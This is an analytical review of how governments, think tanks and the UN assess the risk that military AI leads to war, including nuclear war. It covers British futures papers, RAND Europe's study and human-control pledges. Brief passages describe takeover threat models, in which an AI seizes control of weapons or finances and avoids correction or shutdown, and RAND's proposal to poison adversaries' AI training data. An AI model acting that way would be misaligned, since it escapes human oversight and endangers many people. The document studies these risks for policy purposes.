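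Early findings from the seventh edition of the series contributed to the 2023 update of the Integrated Review, the government's main statement of foreign and defence policy. The centre also planned follow-up projects on what the trends mean for defence and security, and expected to keep some of those papers secret. If the ministry has a specific analysis of AI and nuclear war, it could well be among them.

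### The science office's papers on advanced AI

Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government released several papers beforehand, one of which drew on intelligence assessments, according to its own *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The paper most relevant to war is the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). "Frontier AI" was the government's name for the most capable general-purpose models.

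Officials in the office consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. They asked, among other things, whether AI could threaten human existence, and described what that would require. An AI system would have to receive or seize control of something with very large effects, such as weapons or financial systems, and then use that control while defeating people's attempts to stop it. The harm could also come indirectly, through a conflict resulting from an AI system's actions.

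The office described three routes to such a disaster:

- **Misalignment:** a system that acts on its own pursues a goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or shutdown.
- **Single point of failure:** one company gets so far ahead that its model runs many important systems, which then fail together.
- **Overreliance:** people hand over more and more control until they depend on systems they do not fully understand.

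Overreliance is probably the easiest risk to imagine in a military headquarters, because it doesn't require a machine with its own goals. Suppose Southland gives its missile-warning analysts a program that is right more often than they are. Over ten years, the ministry retires most of the analysts and stops training new ones. When the program produces a strange reading in a crisis, nobody there can do the analysis without it.

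Many of the experts thought an existential disaster very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen, but the office concluded that there was too little evidence to rule it out. This finding is weak because it describes how little anyone knew and gives no probability. The experts were just as divided about when AGI might arrive, with estimates ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office noted that many of the people who expected it soon had a commercial interest in saying so, but accepted that developers may know more than outsiders about their next models.

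For the summit the office also wrote five scenarios for the year 2030, and published them at greater length in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). It scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on several measures, including these:

| Scenario | AI capability | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 |
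| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Countries cooperate most in the scenario where AI achieves least. The office chose the scores when it designed the scenarios, so this pattern is not a finding. It also left out new government policies and mostly happy outcomes so that officials could test their plans against difficult conditions.

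Of the five scenarios in the 2023 paper, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" comes closest to war. In it, freely available AI agents make cyber attacks more frequent and severe, and the incidents grow into conflicts between blocs of countries. None of the scenarios mentions nuclear weapons. The office warned that it had worked quickly and that parts of the scenarios would soon be out of date. AI has already advanced well beyond the level described in the "AI Disappoints" scenario.

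The AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, does more technical work. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its staff test advanced models to find out whether the models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyber attacks, and whether they have abilities that would make them hard to control. These tests produce better evidence about AI models than scenarios can, but they are less informative about war, because a model's behaviour in a laboratory depends on different things from a warning crew's behaviour on a night shift.

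### RAND Europe's study for two ministries

RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research institute, produced the British study that deals most directly with AI and war. The Ministry of Defence's AI unit and the Foreign Office commissioned it in March 2024 to look for strategic risks and opportunities in military AI. Both ministries felt that earlier research had concentrated on the battlefield or on civilian AI safety and had neglected relations between states.

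Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) had about a month to produce *Strategic competition in the age of AI*. They selected roughly 200 sources from a list of 1,500 and interviewed more than 50 officials and experts from government, the United Nations, NATO, AI companies, universities and campaign groups. They also drew on seven outside workshops and webinars and two parliamentary inquiries. Their report is a good guide to what informed people feared in early 2024, but it adds little new evidence on whether those people were right, because the team did not run war games or technical tests.

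Officials from both ministries gave feedback throughout. RAND states, as usual, that its publications do not necessarily reflect its sponsors' opinions, and the study by Black and colleagues was peer reviewed. But the sponsors contributed to the framework, which covers how AI changes a country's strengths, its ability to use them and the competition between states.

#### The ranking

Analysts usually rank risks by multiplying how likely an event is by how much harm it would do. Black and colleagues did not think anyone could estimate the likelihoods well enough, so they considered only how bad each problem could get. Their scale had three levels: a disadvantage in rivalry short of war, a disadvantage in conventional war, and a catastrophe or threat to human existence. They applied it to ten issues:

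1. economic disruption and economic warfare
2. manipulated information, such as deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images)
3. changes in the productivity, size and lethality of armed forces
4. erosion of international rules and institutions
5. repression with the help of AI, and the export of tools for it
6. new power for non-state groups, including access to biological weapons
7. changes in the balance between attack and defence
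8. effects on escalation
9. effects on nuclear weapons
10. the prospect of AGI whose goals conflict with human ones.

They considered manipulated information, stronger non-state groups and AGI potentially the most damaging, along with the attack-defence balance, escalation and nuclear deterrence, which they treated as one cluster because each can make the others worse.

Leaving out likelihood was honest, but it limits how governments can use the list. A remote disaster and a probable one can receive the same rating, so a minister with money for one programme could not use the ratings alone to choose between nuclear talks and defences against engineered viruses. Black and colleagues recommend that governments carry out a proper assessment and keep it updated. Until the evidence improves, they favour policies that would work tolerably well in many possible futures. A reliable telephone line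 between two rival militaries is a plausible example, since it would be useful however capable military AI became.

#### How AI could push a crisis towards war

The argument about escalation starts from the fact that software can make some decisions much faster than a cabinet can meet. A government facing a faster opponent has less time to think, and it may hurry even against a slow opponent because it does not know how much that opponent has automated.

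AI may also make a first strike more accurate, or leaders may merely believe that it has. Black and colleagues point out that the belief alone could make a government fire early, as with Southland's fears for its submarines.

Outside observers would struggle to correct such beliefs. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person approves each action of a drone or a command system. Even if an intelligence agency found out, the next software update could make its answer wrong. Black and colleagues also found some evidence that governments overrate their rivals' progress with military AI and willingness to relax human control. Because governments also know their own delays and budget problems in detail, two countries can each conclude that they are behind.

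False information adds to the confusion. A deepfake could provoke a confrontation over something that never happened. Leaders who have learned to distrust everything on their screens might ignore true reports and rely on instinct. A state could also attack a pipeline with drones and then blame a malfunction. The victim would have to risk either ignoring a deliberate attack or retaliating for an accident.

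Diplomats traditionally calm a crisis by slowing military movements, so that leaders have time to assess the situation and talk. Forces whose advantage depends on machine speed will be reluctant to slow down.

On this argument, AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no one puts it in charge of launching weapons. AI in submarine detection, early warning, target identification or conventional missile strikes could make leaders doubt that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. Countries that already have such doubts may then accept riskier automation in their own nuclear forces, which would make a crisis even more dangerous. AI models used in nuclear command could also fail in unfamiliar conditions, or an enemy could trick them.

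Black and colleagues also consider how AI could reduce the risk of war. Software does not get tired or angry, and better early warning could give leaders more accurate information sooner. AI could help inspectors check compliance with arms control treaties. Analysts could use it with commercial satellite images to show publicly who carried out a covert attack, without exposing secret sources. An automatic retaliation system might even strengthen deterrence by making a response more certain, though it would bring obvious dangers.

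The study leaves open whether AI will favour attack or defence in the long run. Drones have already proved useful in Ukraine, but armies keep developing ways to stop them. Crisis stability depends heavily on what leaders believe about a disarming strike, and the evidence on this is mostly expert opinion and deterrence theory. RAND developed much of that theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and Black and colleagues say it needs updating for decisions that people and machines make together.

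#### The recommendations

Black and colleagues recommended that Britain adopt military AI faster, make it harder for hostile states and groups to benefit from it, and help to write international rules. Their eight priority actions were to:

- invest in defence AI and increase resilience against accidents and misuse
- restrict, slow or raise the cost of adversaries' military AI
- lead in finding military AI risks and sharing what Britain learns
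- agree transparency measures with allies and with competitors such as China
- build international norms of responsible behaviour, as a step towards binding agreements
- work in small groups of states on urgent nuclear and biological risks
- research how AI could help to verify agreements, and how to verify agreements about AI
- eventually merge the many overlapping forums into a clearer system.

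The study suggested that the five recognised nuclear powers agree on common definitions, keep a person in the loop for any decision to use a nuclear weapon, and promise not to target each other's nuclear command with AI or uncrewed systems. A state could also declare a moratorium on AI in its own nuclear command and hope that others follow. Britain had pledged to keep human control of nuclear launch before the study appeared.

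Some of the smaller ideas are more original. In a tense period, a country could signal how closely humans are overseeing its drones. Rivals could also agree not to jam each other's uncrewed craft, because a drone that loses contact with its operator may have to operate without human control. One possible model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave the American and Soviet navies rules of behaviour and a way to report and discuss dangerous encounters.

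Several recommendations by Black and colleagues conflict. They want the armed forces to buy AI that is 60 to 80 per cent ready and improve it with feedback from users, which resembles Hegseth's preference for speed, but they also call for testing and certification. They want Britain to be able to sabotage hostile military AI, poison the data it learns from, and undermine an enemy commander's trust in it. Such operations could be useful in a war, but a radar network may serve both conventional defence and nuclear warning, and an opponent who discovers poisoned data in one part of it cannot be sure that the rest is clean. That would create the uncertainty that Black and colleagues regard as a cause of escalation. They ask for "careful calibration" and would put nuclear command off limits, but systems with both conventional and nuclear uses could still be targeted.

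Black and colleagues fear that serious rules for military AI might come only after a disaster or near-disaster, as happened with nuclear weapons. American and Soviet talks in the 1950s achieved little, and the first big nuclear test ban came in 1963, a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The British government put RAND's report on its website on 8 October 2024, labelled it an "independent report" and promised further work to inform Britain's diplomacy on military AI. The label suggests that ministers wanted some distance from the report's recommendations. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a chapter that RAND also lists among its publications, covers similar topics and discusses the danger of an escalating race for AGI.

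### France

Anyone comparing British, French, Chinese and Russian thinking has to rely heavily on experts outside government. The European Leadership Network's *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) is one of four annotated reading lists that such experts compiled, each covering one of these countries. The arms control bureau of the US State Department paid for the project. The lists help newcomers find the debate in each country, but they don't show what the four governments have decided.

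The French defence ministry created an agency for military AI, AMIAD, in 2024. Its main job is to develop AI for the armed forces and help them adopt it. The ministry's ethics committee, which began work in 2020, comes closer to publicly examining the dangers. In a 2021 opinion, it rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders stay in control. The opinion dealt with the morality and legality of weapons, which overlaps only partly with the question of how a war might start. The committee advises the minister and cannot bind the armed forces.

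France's national strategic review, updated in 2025, has more authority because it states the government's own view of threats and priorities. It is less useful as analysis because governments write such reviews to announce conclusions and seldom publish the studies or disagreements behind them.

### China

A 2017 Chinese national plan called AI a strategic technology and aimed for China to lead the world in AI investment by 2030. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the state expects private companies to support military modernisation, and Black and colleagues note that the law can compel them to. But the policy works less smoothly than foreigners fear, and Chinese commentators have complained about slow progress.

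The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expects future wars to be "intelligentised", with AI used in every part of the fighting. It sees war as a confrontation between whole systems, in which each side tries to break the links between the other's sensors, commanders and weapons. This approach matters for nuclear stability even in a conventional war. If China attacked an American communications network to win a conventional battle, and the network also carried nuclear warnings, the United States might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear one.

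Chinese military researchers have written in professional journals about AI that fails when battlefield conditions differ from its training data, enemies who deceive it with false inputs, and fighting that moves too fast for political leaders to control. British and American writers have largely the same worries.

Scholars outside China have collected dozens of these articles, usually by searching databases for particular terms and reading the results. The method is reasonable, but it is easy to conclude too much from it. If a scholar searches for articles that mention both AI and escalation and finds 60, all 60 will discuss escalation because they were chosen for it, so they cannot show whether most officers share the concern or only a few academics do.

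An engineer may also emphasise a weakness because he wants money to fix it. Some articles summarise American writing, so the worries in them may be American. Censors and editors affect what is published, and since 2023 China has restricted foreign access to its largest academic database. The articles are good evidence that people in the PLA know about these problems, but weak evidence that the PLA has changed a plan, delayed a weapon or kept AI out of its nuclear forces.

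Official sources do little to fill this gap. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) concludes that both China and the United States remain opaque about AI in nuclear command, and attributes this to a rivalry in which each government puts advantage ahead of stability. The United States is more open about some things, since its law on human control, congressional hearings and Pentagon directives are public. But the comparison seems fair on the question of which AI systems are already used in nuclear command.

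### Russia

Russia's defence ministry has had a department for AI since 2022. The ministry also runs Era, a military technology park on the Black Sea coast that opened in 2018. Outsiders know little about what either has concluded on the risks of AI, and Russian officials mostly discuss the subject in speeches, interviews and diplomatic statements.

Much of the foreign research therefore starts from history. A volume from SIPRI (2019), a peace research institute in Stockholm, has a chapter on autonomy in Russian nuclear forces that covers Soviet computers in missile defence and early warning, and the 1983 false alarm that the duty officer Stanislav Petrov refused to believe. The Soviet record is valuable because it concerns real systems and mistakes, but it cannot show how today's Russian commanders would use machine learning, which works quite differently from the computers Petrov's unit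 had.

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) summarises how Russia and China are modernising their nuclear forces and bringing AI into their militaries. It suggests judging the danger by the role people play, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and how AI affects the balance between attack and defence. These are sensible questions to ask about Russia, but the first two are the hardest to answer from outside, for the reasons Black and colleagues gave about software.

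*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) compares the views of the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain). It recommends that they quickly agree to a moratorium on high-risk AI models in nuclear command, while experts work on technical matters, such as how to assure human oversight, in unofficial talks. Compliance with a moratorium would be hard to check, particularly in countries that publish nothing about their systems.

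### NATO and smaller states

NATO's Science and Technology Organization brings together defence researchers from member countries and publishes long-range surveys of new technology, including AI. The surveys are similar in scope to the British futures work. NATO's policies require its members' agreement, so the surveys do not commit the alliance, just as *Global Strategic Trends* does not commit the British government.

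Sweden contributed staff to *Global Strategic Trends*, and the British centre has published a separate study of what the trends mean for the Nordic countries. The Netherlands has concentrated on diplomacy. In February 2023 it held the first conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, where, by Black and colleagues' count, 57 countries endorsed a "call to action". A text endorsed by so many governments in two days was bound to be general, but the conference gave countries without nuclear weapons a place in the discussion.

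India's armed forces released a framework in October 2024 for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy. It covers the reliability and safety of these systems in general. Both are especially pressing concerns for India because missiles fired between India and Pakistan would arrive within minutes, leaving very little time to catch a program's mistake.

### Comparing the public record

| Country | Public reasoning about how AI could cause war | Public positions | Main gap |
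|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Substantial, much of it from commissioned or retired experts | Laws, directives, strategies | Test results and reviews of nuclear systems |
| Britain | Substantial, from officials and contractors | Policy papers and pledges | Whether ministers accept the reasoning |
| France | Some, mainly on the ethics of weapons | Strategic reviews and pledges | Studies behind the positions |
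| China | Articles by individual military researchers | National plans and diplomatic statements | Official assessments, and any effect on the PLA's plans |
| Russia | Very little | Speeches and diplomatic statements | Nearly everything |

A country's place in this table depends on how much it publishes as well as how carefully its officials think. Russia's general staff may have excellent studies that it keeps secret, and Britain may have published a long report that no one in the cabinet read.

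The imbalance can still do harm. A Chinese analyst can download RAND's study and learn that British officials were worried enough about escalation to pay for it. Without an equivalent Chinese document, a British analyst may assume that Chinese commanders are less worried and more willing to automate. Black and colleagues wanted states to publish more of their doctrine on military AI partly because they thought governments were already prone to that error.

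## Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

The five recognised nuclear powers have all said in some form that a person, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and so have India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association, which collects these pledges, lists none from Israel or North Korea. Some pledges cover only the final decision, while others also cover the information that leads to it.

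### How the pledge spread

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed the pledge that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China on how AI affects crisis stability.

The commission was enthusiastic about military AI in general. According to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), the commission expected AI to speed up finding and hitting targets, and eventually to link many sensors and weapons into a network. People would keep the power to authorise a nuclear strike, while machines would do more of the work that comes before any strike.

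Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 promised "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in the country's strategic systems. Two months later, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review that October used almost the same words and covered decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

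In 2023 the State Department drafted a declaration on responsible military AI for other countries to join. The first version included a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons, but the published version omits it. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported that in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western pledge. China did so in part that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

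| Date | Who | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | US commission (advice only) | "only human beings can authorize" | Authorisation |
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control" | Control by political leaders, with no stage named |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "informing and executing" | Information before the decision and action after it |
| October 2022 | United States | "informing and executing" | The same, for starting and ending nuclear use |
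| November 2024 | United States, China | "the decision to use" | The decision |
| December 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution" | Carrying out the president's decision |
| November 2025 | China | "ultimate responsibility" | Weapons systems in general |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decisions, including some short of launch |
| May 2026 | United States | "in all cases" a human in the loop | Informing and executing, for starting and ending nuclear use |
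| 2026 | Russia | human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general, with no stage named |
| 2026 | France | Refers back to August 2022 | Informing and executing |

### What the words cover

A country keeps a promise worded like the one by Biden and Xi as long as a person gives the order to use nuclear weapons, even if that person relies entirely on a warning from software. A promise that covers "informing" the decision also requires a person to help turn the radar and satellite data into that warning.

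It is hard to say how much the joint paper covers, because it applies only to "critical" actions and no government has published a list of them. The word "involvement" is also weak, since it would include an officer who only reads a summary and passes it on.

The wider wording also allows AI to be part of the process. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Two months later the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. Both statements can be true if people work alongside the software, but the public cannot judge how closely those people check it.

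The administration also slightly changed the wording of the American commitment. The 2022 text promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing decisions about using nuclear weapons. The 2026 text drops that phrase and adds "in all cases". The change could be read as strengthening the commitment, because it makes no exception for minor actions, or as weakening it, because one person anywhere in the chain would now be enough. The drafters probably didn't intend to change the meaning, since American diplomats had joined Britain and France in repeating the original wording at the United Nations in October 2025.

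China's white paper is less specific than the Biden–Xi statement of a year earlier. It calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", but the sentence does not mention nuclear weapons or launch decisions. The Biden–Xi statement, one sentence from a meeting with a president who has left office, therefore remains China's clearest commitment on the subject.

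Russia describes its practice but makes no promise. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, it states that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, under strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. In an earlier comment to the United Nations, Russia had objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them, though the wording in its own report is no better defined.

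Pakistan has endorsed broader language than India. It joined the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 conference in Seoul on military AI, and that document calls for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said only that nuclear decisions would remain under human control.

### American rules after June 2026

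Fewer documents support the American pledge now than in 2024. A framework that accompanied President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and replaced it as the main policy on AI in national security, but it is less clear whether every part of the framework lapsed too.

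A memorandum cannot repeal section 1638, Congress's statement of policy on "positive human actions" in nuclear orders. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, overstates the section's force by citing it as one of the legal barriers to fully autonomous nuclear decisions. The policy applies only after the president has decided, and the section sets no penalty for ignoring it.

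On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer ban in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. It covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's language on military AI largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft.

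The clause uses the narrow wording, however. The committee left out the part of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill that would also keep AI out of nuclear targeting. Under the committee's draft, software could choose the targets and plan the strike as long as a person decided to launch it.

The House Armed Services Committee had approved a less detailed bill five days earlier. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and leave the specifics largely to the department. In early December it was still unclear whether negotiators from the two chambers would keep the Senate's clause.

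### The argument in steps

Most of the pledges give a conclusion without the reasoning. The fullest official reasoning is in the preamble to a resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It connects malfunctions, intrusion, bias and misleading output from AI to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Spelled out, the case for human control runs as follows:

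1. Machines make mistakes, especially in situations their makers did not prepare them for.
2. Nobody can undo a mistaken nuclear launch.
3. A person who checks the machine will catch enough of its mistakes, without making a genuine order too slow or unreliable.
4. Therefore a person must authorise any launch.

The claim about mistakes is well supported. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a research school in Singapore, points out that developers have little data on which to train or test AI for nuclear command. There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so there is no data from one. A system that does well in simulations may still fail in a real crisis.

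A missile launch is generally irreversible, but destruct devices like those that Kirkpatrick's committee considered in 1992 could stop some missiles in flight. Without such a device, a government can only warn the target country and hope that its leaders believe the warning.

The pledges are based on the assumption that a human check works, which is the weakest of the premises. How well the check works depends on who does it and what that person knows.

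### The Soviet Perimeter system

During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed its leaders. Published accounts differ on whether a person would have made the final decision to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically passed launch authority to the lower-level official operating it. Ford (2026), a former senior arms control official at the State Department, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that the system would apparently launch all the remaining weapons itself once sensors had confirmed nuclear strikes and it had lost contact with the General Staff. He believes Russia still has the system in service.

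On either account, Perimeter supports the claim that machines err in unfamiliar situations, even though it was built on fixed rules. If a nuclear weapon had exploded by accident at a Soviet base during a breakdown in communications, the two events together could have looked like the attack Perimeter's designers had in mind. Requiring both conditions made a mistake less likely but could not cover events nobody had thought of. Schwartz and Horowitz expect machine learning to make this worse, because people may not understand how such a system reaches its conclusions.

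Perimeter was meant to launch only after a nuclear war had begun. A false trigger would have started one, and the launch would have been as irreversible as any other.

The human check looks much weaker in Schwartz and Horowitz's version, in which the officer receives authority because he has lost contact with everyone above him. He could still have refused to fire, as Stanislav Petrov refused to believe a false alarm in 1983, but he would have had little evidence for refusing, with few people to ask and little to compare with the sensor reports.

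Yet this version of Perimeter satisfies the American commission's formula, since a human officer authorises the launch. It may even satisfy the statement by Biden and Xi, because neither text specifies which human must decide. The American pledges, which refer to decisions by the president, and Britain's, which refers to political control, are stricter. Russia's statement mentions oversight by the highest leaders, but leaders who switched on such a system during a crisis could say they had exercised that oversight. Only Ford's version, in which the machine launches the missiles by itself, clearly breaks every pledge.

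### A leader who sees only what software passes on

A person can catch a machine's mistake only with information that the machine lacks. Suppose the president of Southland gets all her information about an attack from one program. If she is cautious and disbelieves nine warnings out of ten, she will reject 90 per cent of the false alarms but also 90 per cent of the warnings of real attacks, because the two look the same on her screen.

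Now suppose the president can telephone a radar crew that works from its own equipment and is right nine times in ten. If she follows its advice, she still rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms, but she now also recognises 90 per cent of the real attacks. A human makes the decision in both cases, so the improvement comes from the crew's independent information.

She may have other evidence, such as whether relations with Northland were calm last week. If the same software also summarises the diplomatic cables, that evidence is less independent than it looks. A weak check is especially dangerous here because the software is no less likely to make mistakes and a launch is no easier to undo. This danger is the best argument for including "informing" in the pledge.

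Ford would compare the position of a president who has AI with the president's position today. An American president warned of an attack would have a few minutes to choose from a limited menu of plans that officers had prepared in advance. AI might let the president ask to spare certain targets and see the likely civilian deaths, which would leave more room for the president's own moral judgement. That seems plausible, but although such a tool would improve the choice of response, it would not help show whether the warning was true.

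### A state that fears losing its leaders

Suppose Northland's first missiles could kill Southland's president and everyone able to pass on her orders, which is called decapitation. Requiring human authorisation then has a serious drawback for Southland, because a genuine order to retaliate may never arrive. Northland may notice this and become less afraid to attack.

Southland can accept that machines err and that a launch is irreversible and still be tempted to automate. Its leaders would be comparing two risks of nuclear war. If the two wars would be about equally terrible, the comparison is simple: automation makes Southland safer only if

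fall in the yearly chance of attack > yearly chance of a mistaken automatic launch

If automation cut the chance of attack from 1 in 500 a year to 1 in 1,000, for example, the system would have to launch by mistake less than once in a thousand years on average to reduce the overall risk. Engineers could not demonstrate that by testing. The chance of attack is just as uncertain, and a frightened government is likely to overestimate it.

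The threat of retaliation protects Southland only if Northland believes it before attacking, since retaliating after Southland's cities are destroyed would not bring anyone back. Southland could therefore get much of the benefit of an automatic system just by claiming to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz note that other governments would find such a claim extremely hard to check.

The two scholars describe other pressures to automate. A government that expects AI to make conventional war faster may fear that it will lose before it can react. A government that is already losing may automate its nuclear threat to force the other side to back down. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own automatic system, or "dead hand".

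A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, however, can prepare to retaliate without handing the decision to a machine. It can authorise other people in advance, as Britain does by placing sealed letters from the prime minister aboard its missile submarines. It can also make its weapons and communications harder to destroy, which Schwartz and Horowitz recommend because it reduces the temptation to automate. Advance authorisation has its own dangers, since more people could launch without a fresh order, but both measures leave the judgement with a person. The argument for human authorisation therefore holds even for a state that fears such a strike, provided it can afford forces that would survive one.

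### Whether the pledge costs anything

Many experts think governments would have kept humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons even without promising to. Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because launch authority is the power leaders would be least willing to give to a computer.

AI Frontiers argues that politicians who would never let a machine choose a Supreme Court judge will not let one choose nuclear war, and that a democratic leader who suggested it would probably lose office. It adds that authoritarian rulers are even less likely to share power. China's command rules, for example, allow only the chairman of the Central Military Commission to authorize a launch.

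Armed forces also have less need for AI in nuclear decisions than in other operations. They want AI to find moving targets and strike them repeatedly, whereas nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which involved AI for nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about ordinary Chinese military purchasing, but the requests were public, so a secret project to automate nuclear launch would be very unlikely to appear among them.

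The Soviet system Perimeter is the main problem for this view. Soviet leaders guarded their power as closely as other leaders do, yet they built it to take the decision away from them after an attack. A ruler who distrusts his generals may prefer a machine that follows his instructions after his death. Ford acknowledges the Soviet exception and does not rule out North Korea taking a similar step.

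Ford himself sees some logic in giving AI control of nuclear weapons after an all-out nuclear war has begun. The task would be to find and destroy the enemy's remaining weapons as fast as possible, which he considers a largely mechanical problem. He compares it to a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. He admits that this would be inconsistent with the Biden–Xi statement, but doubts that anyone would care much by then. His comparison depends on software being able to distinguish an all-out war from a limited one that leaders were still trying to stop, despite damaged sensors and broken communications.

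Automation might also make nuclear threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. They described an invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. They told some respondents, chosen at random, that an automated system would carry out the threat, and told the others that people would control it. The automated threat made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch, and made the politicians nine points more likely to support backing down.

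The result for the politicians could easily be due to chance, since a gap of nine points could represent only about five people if the two groups were of equal size. The politicians also did not find the automated threat more believable on average. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that it made them more uncertain, which may have been enough to make some of them cautious. People answering a questionnaire also risk nothing. Still, the survey gives some reason to think that a government could gain from automating its threats and would give up that advantage if it pledged not to.

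Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that anyone could verify a ban on automatic launch, but they argue that a formal public commitment would increase the consequences of breaking it, particularly if each country also wrote the ban into its own law. Officials who oppose a risky project can point to the commitment, as can foreign governments that learn of the project.

Kimball calls the pledge necessary but insufficient. In a later article, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, complains that governments have agreed no definitions, rules or means of holding each other to account. He proposes several ways to give the promise more substance:

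- Keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from the systems that can launch weapons.
- Keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets, both in war plans and during a war.
- Have military officials report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, and have independent auditors check it.
- Abandon plans for prompt retaliation, so that leaders have more time.

The proposal to disconnect AI from nuclear launch systems is attractive because engineers could verify this by inspecting the equipment. It would prevent a program from launching weapons directly, but it would not help a president misled by a program's output. Giving the president more time to decide would address that problem better, but nuclear powers have been much less willing to discuss it.

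### The 2025 United Nations resolution

If human control cost nuclear-armed states nothing, they might have welcomed a UN resolution in favour of it. None of them voted for one.

Mexico proposed the resolution in October 2025 with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. In it, the General Assembly:

- demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI
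- urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to inform other countries voluntarily about how they apply them
- called for common understandings and measures to build confidence, through existing forums
- put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session.

The resolution is not legally binding, although "demands" is a strong word in diplomacy. It creates no new body and needs no money, as Mexico's representative stressed. It is broader than most national pledges because it applies to the whole command system. Read literally, it would require human oversight of software that schedules missile repairs as well as software that warns of an attack.

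The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States as voting against it. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

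In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), Britain, France and the United States jointly objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated their own pledge on "informing and executing". The complaint has some basis, because the preamble mentions opportunities for AI in verifying disarmament and reducing risk, but not in making warning systems more accurate.

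That is a weak reason for voting no, however. Australia also wanted more about the benefits but voted in favour, and Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities but abstained. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers may have had another motive, which was to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The United States was more open about this when it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States warned of a "global governance regime" that would place a critical technology under central control.

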